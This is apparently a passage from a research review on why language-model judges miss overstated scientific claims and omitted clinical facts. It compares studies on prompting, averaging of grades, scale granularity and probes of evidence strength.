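One result from Chen and colleagues seems to show a different standard. The model that checked their edits marked the edited sentence as claiming more in 24.1% of scope edits but only 8.8% of strength edits. In an earlier version of the procedure, it rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, and its responses described each change but treated it as unimportant. However, the question in the printed prompt is whether the edited sentence's scope is broader, and by the paper's definition a strength edit leaves scope unchanged, so the model's answers may have been correct. The paper also describes the judges' grades as measuring how well scoped a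 sentence is, so the gap of 0.121 may partly have the same cause.

If judges had a different standard, telling them what to look for should not help much, unless they simply adopt the new standard on request. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 198 pairs of claims, each with a cited passage that supported one claim but not the other, slightly stronger one. In one example, the passage says that an Ebola case typically leads to 1.5 to 2 further cases, and the stronger claim gives the figure as 2. When asked whether the passage supported each claim, the judges failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2% of cases. When told to check whether the claim was stronger than the evidence, they failed in 24.5%. Giving them irrelevant criteria instead did not help.

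In about half of the failures, judges could apply the right standard but didn't do so unprompted. This fits a readout failure, where the judge has the concept but doesn't use it, better than a missing concept. It doesn't show which standard a judge uses when the prompt doesn't specify one. The remaining quarter of cases could have any of the three causes.

A coarse scale could explain some failures, since Wang and colleagues count a tie as a failure. But their more successful prompt allowed only two scores, while their ordinary prompt allowed three, so a finer scale does not explain the improvement. In the study by Chen and colleagues, judges that used more distinct grades were somewhat more sensitive (a correlation of about 0.5), but with seven judges this could easily be chance.

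Unstable grades are a related problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade for the same sentence only 41% of the time. Keeping S high for such a judge requires a high cutoff, which hides small but real reactions. If random variation were the whole explanation, averaging four grades would raise R from 32% to about 84%, assuming that the variation follows a normal curve and that every overstatement lowers the true grade equally. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested whether averaging helps.

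Evidence from medicine suggests that averaging may do much less. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had judges compare clinical notes with consultation transcripts. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised the scores for missing facts by at most 0.05. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with a scale from 0 to 10 raised them by 0.04 to 0.07.

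Telling the judge what to check helped more. The best ordinary design flagged 8.3% of notes with missing facts and 6.5% of correct notes. A prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one, and gave it more room to reason, flagged 36.9% of notes with missing facts and 6.2% of correct notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025) similarly found that models are poor at noticing deleted text but do much better when a placeholder marks the gap.

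This might explain why judges miss a deleted hedge, since nothing in the edited sentence marks where it was. But it does not explain why they missed added intensifiers almost as often, since an added intensifier is visible in the text. It also does not explain why they noticed deleted conditions more often than either. Deleted conditions may be easier to notice because deleting one is a larger edit.

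Probes have not settled whether models represent the strength of evidence in a usable form. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes on 22 models to sort clinical claims into four grades of evidence. The probes' median accuracy was 47%, while the models' stated grades were right about 22% of the time. But 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been slightly more accurate than the median probe. The probes did find some signal, scoring 71.8 on a measure less affected by this imbalance, where chance is 50. However, that signal came largely from word choice and did not carry over to new topics, so it is weak evidence that a judge represents how well a claim is supported.

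All three explanations assume that people would do better. The annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues saw both sentences together and were asked directly which one claimed too much, while the judges graded each sentence separately. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught missing facts about as often as other mistakes. Nobody has had people grade the edited scientific claims one at a time, so it is unclear whether an R of 0.319 is below the human level.
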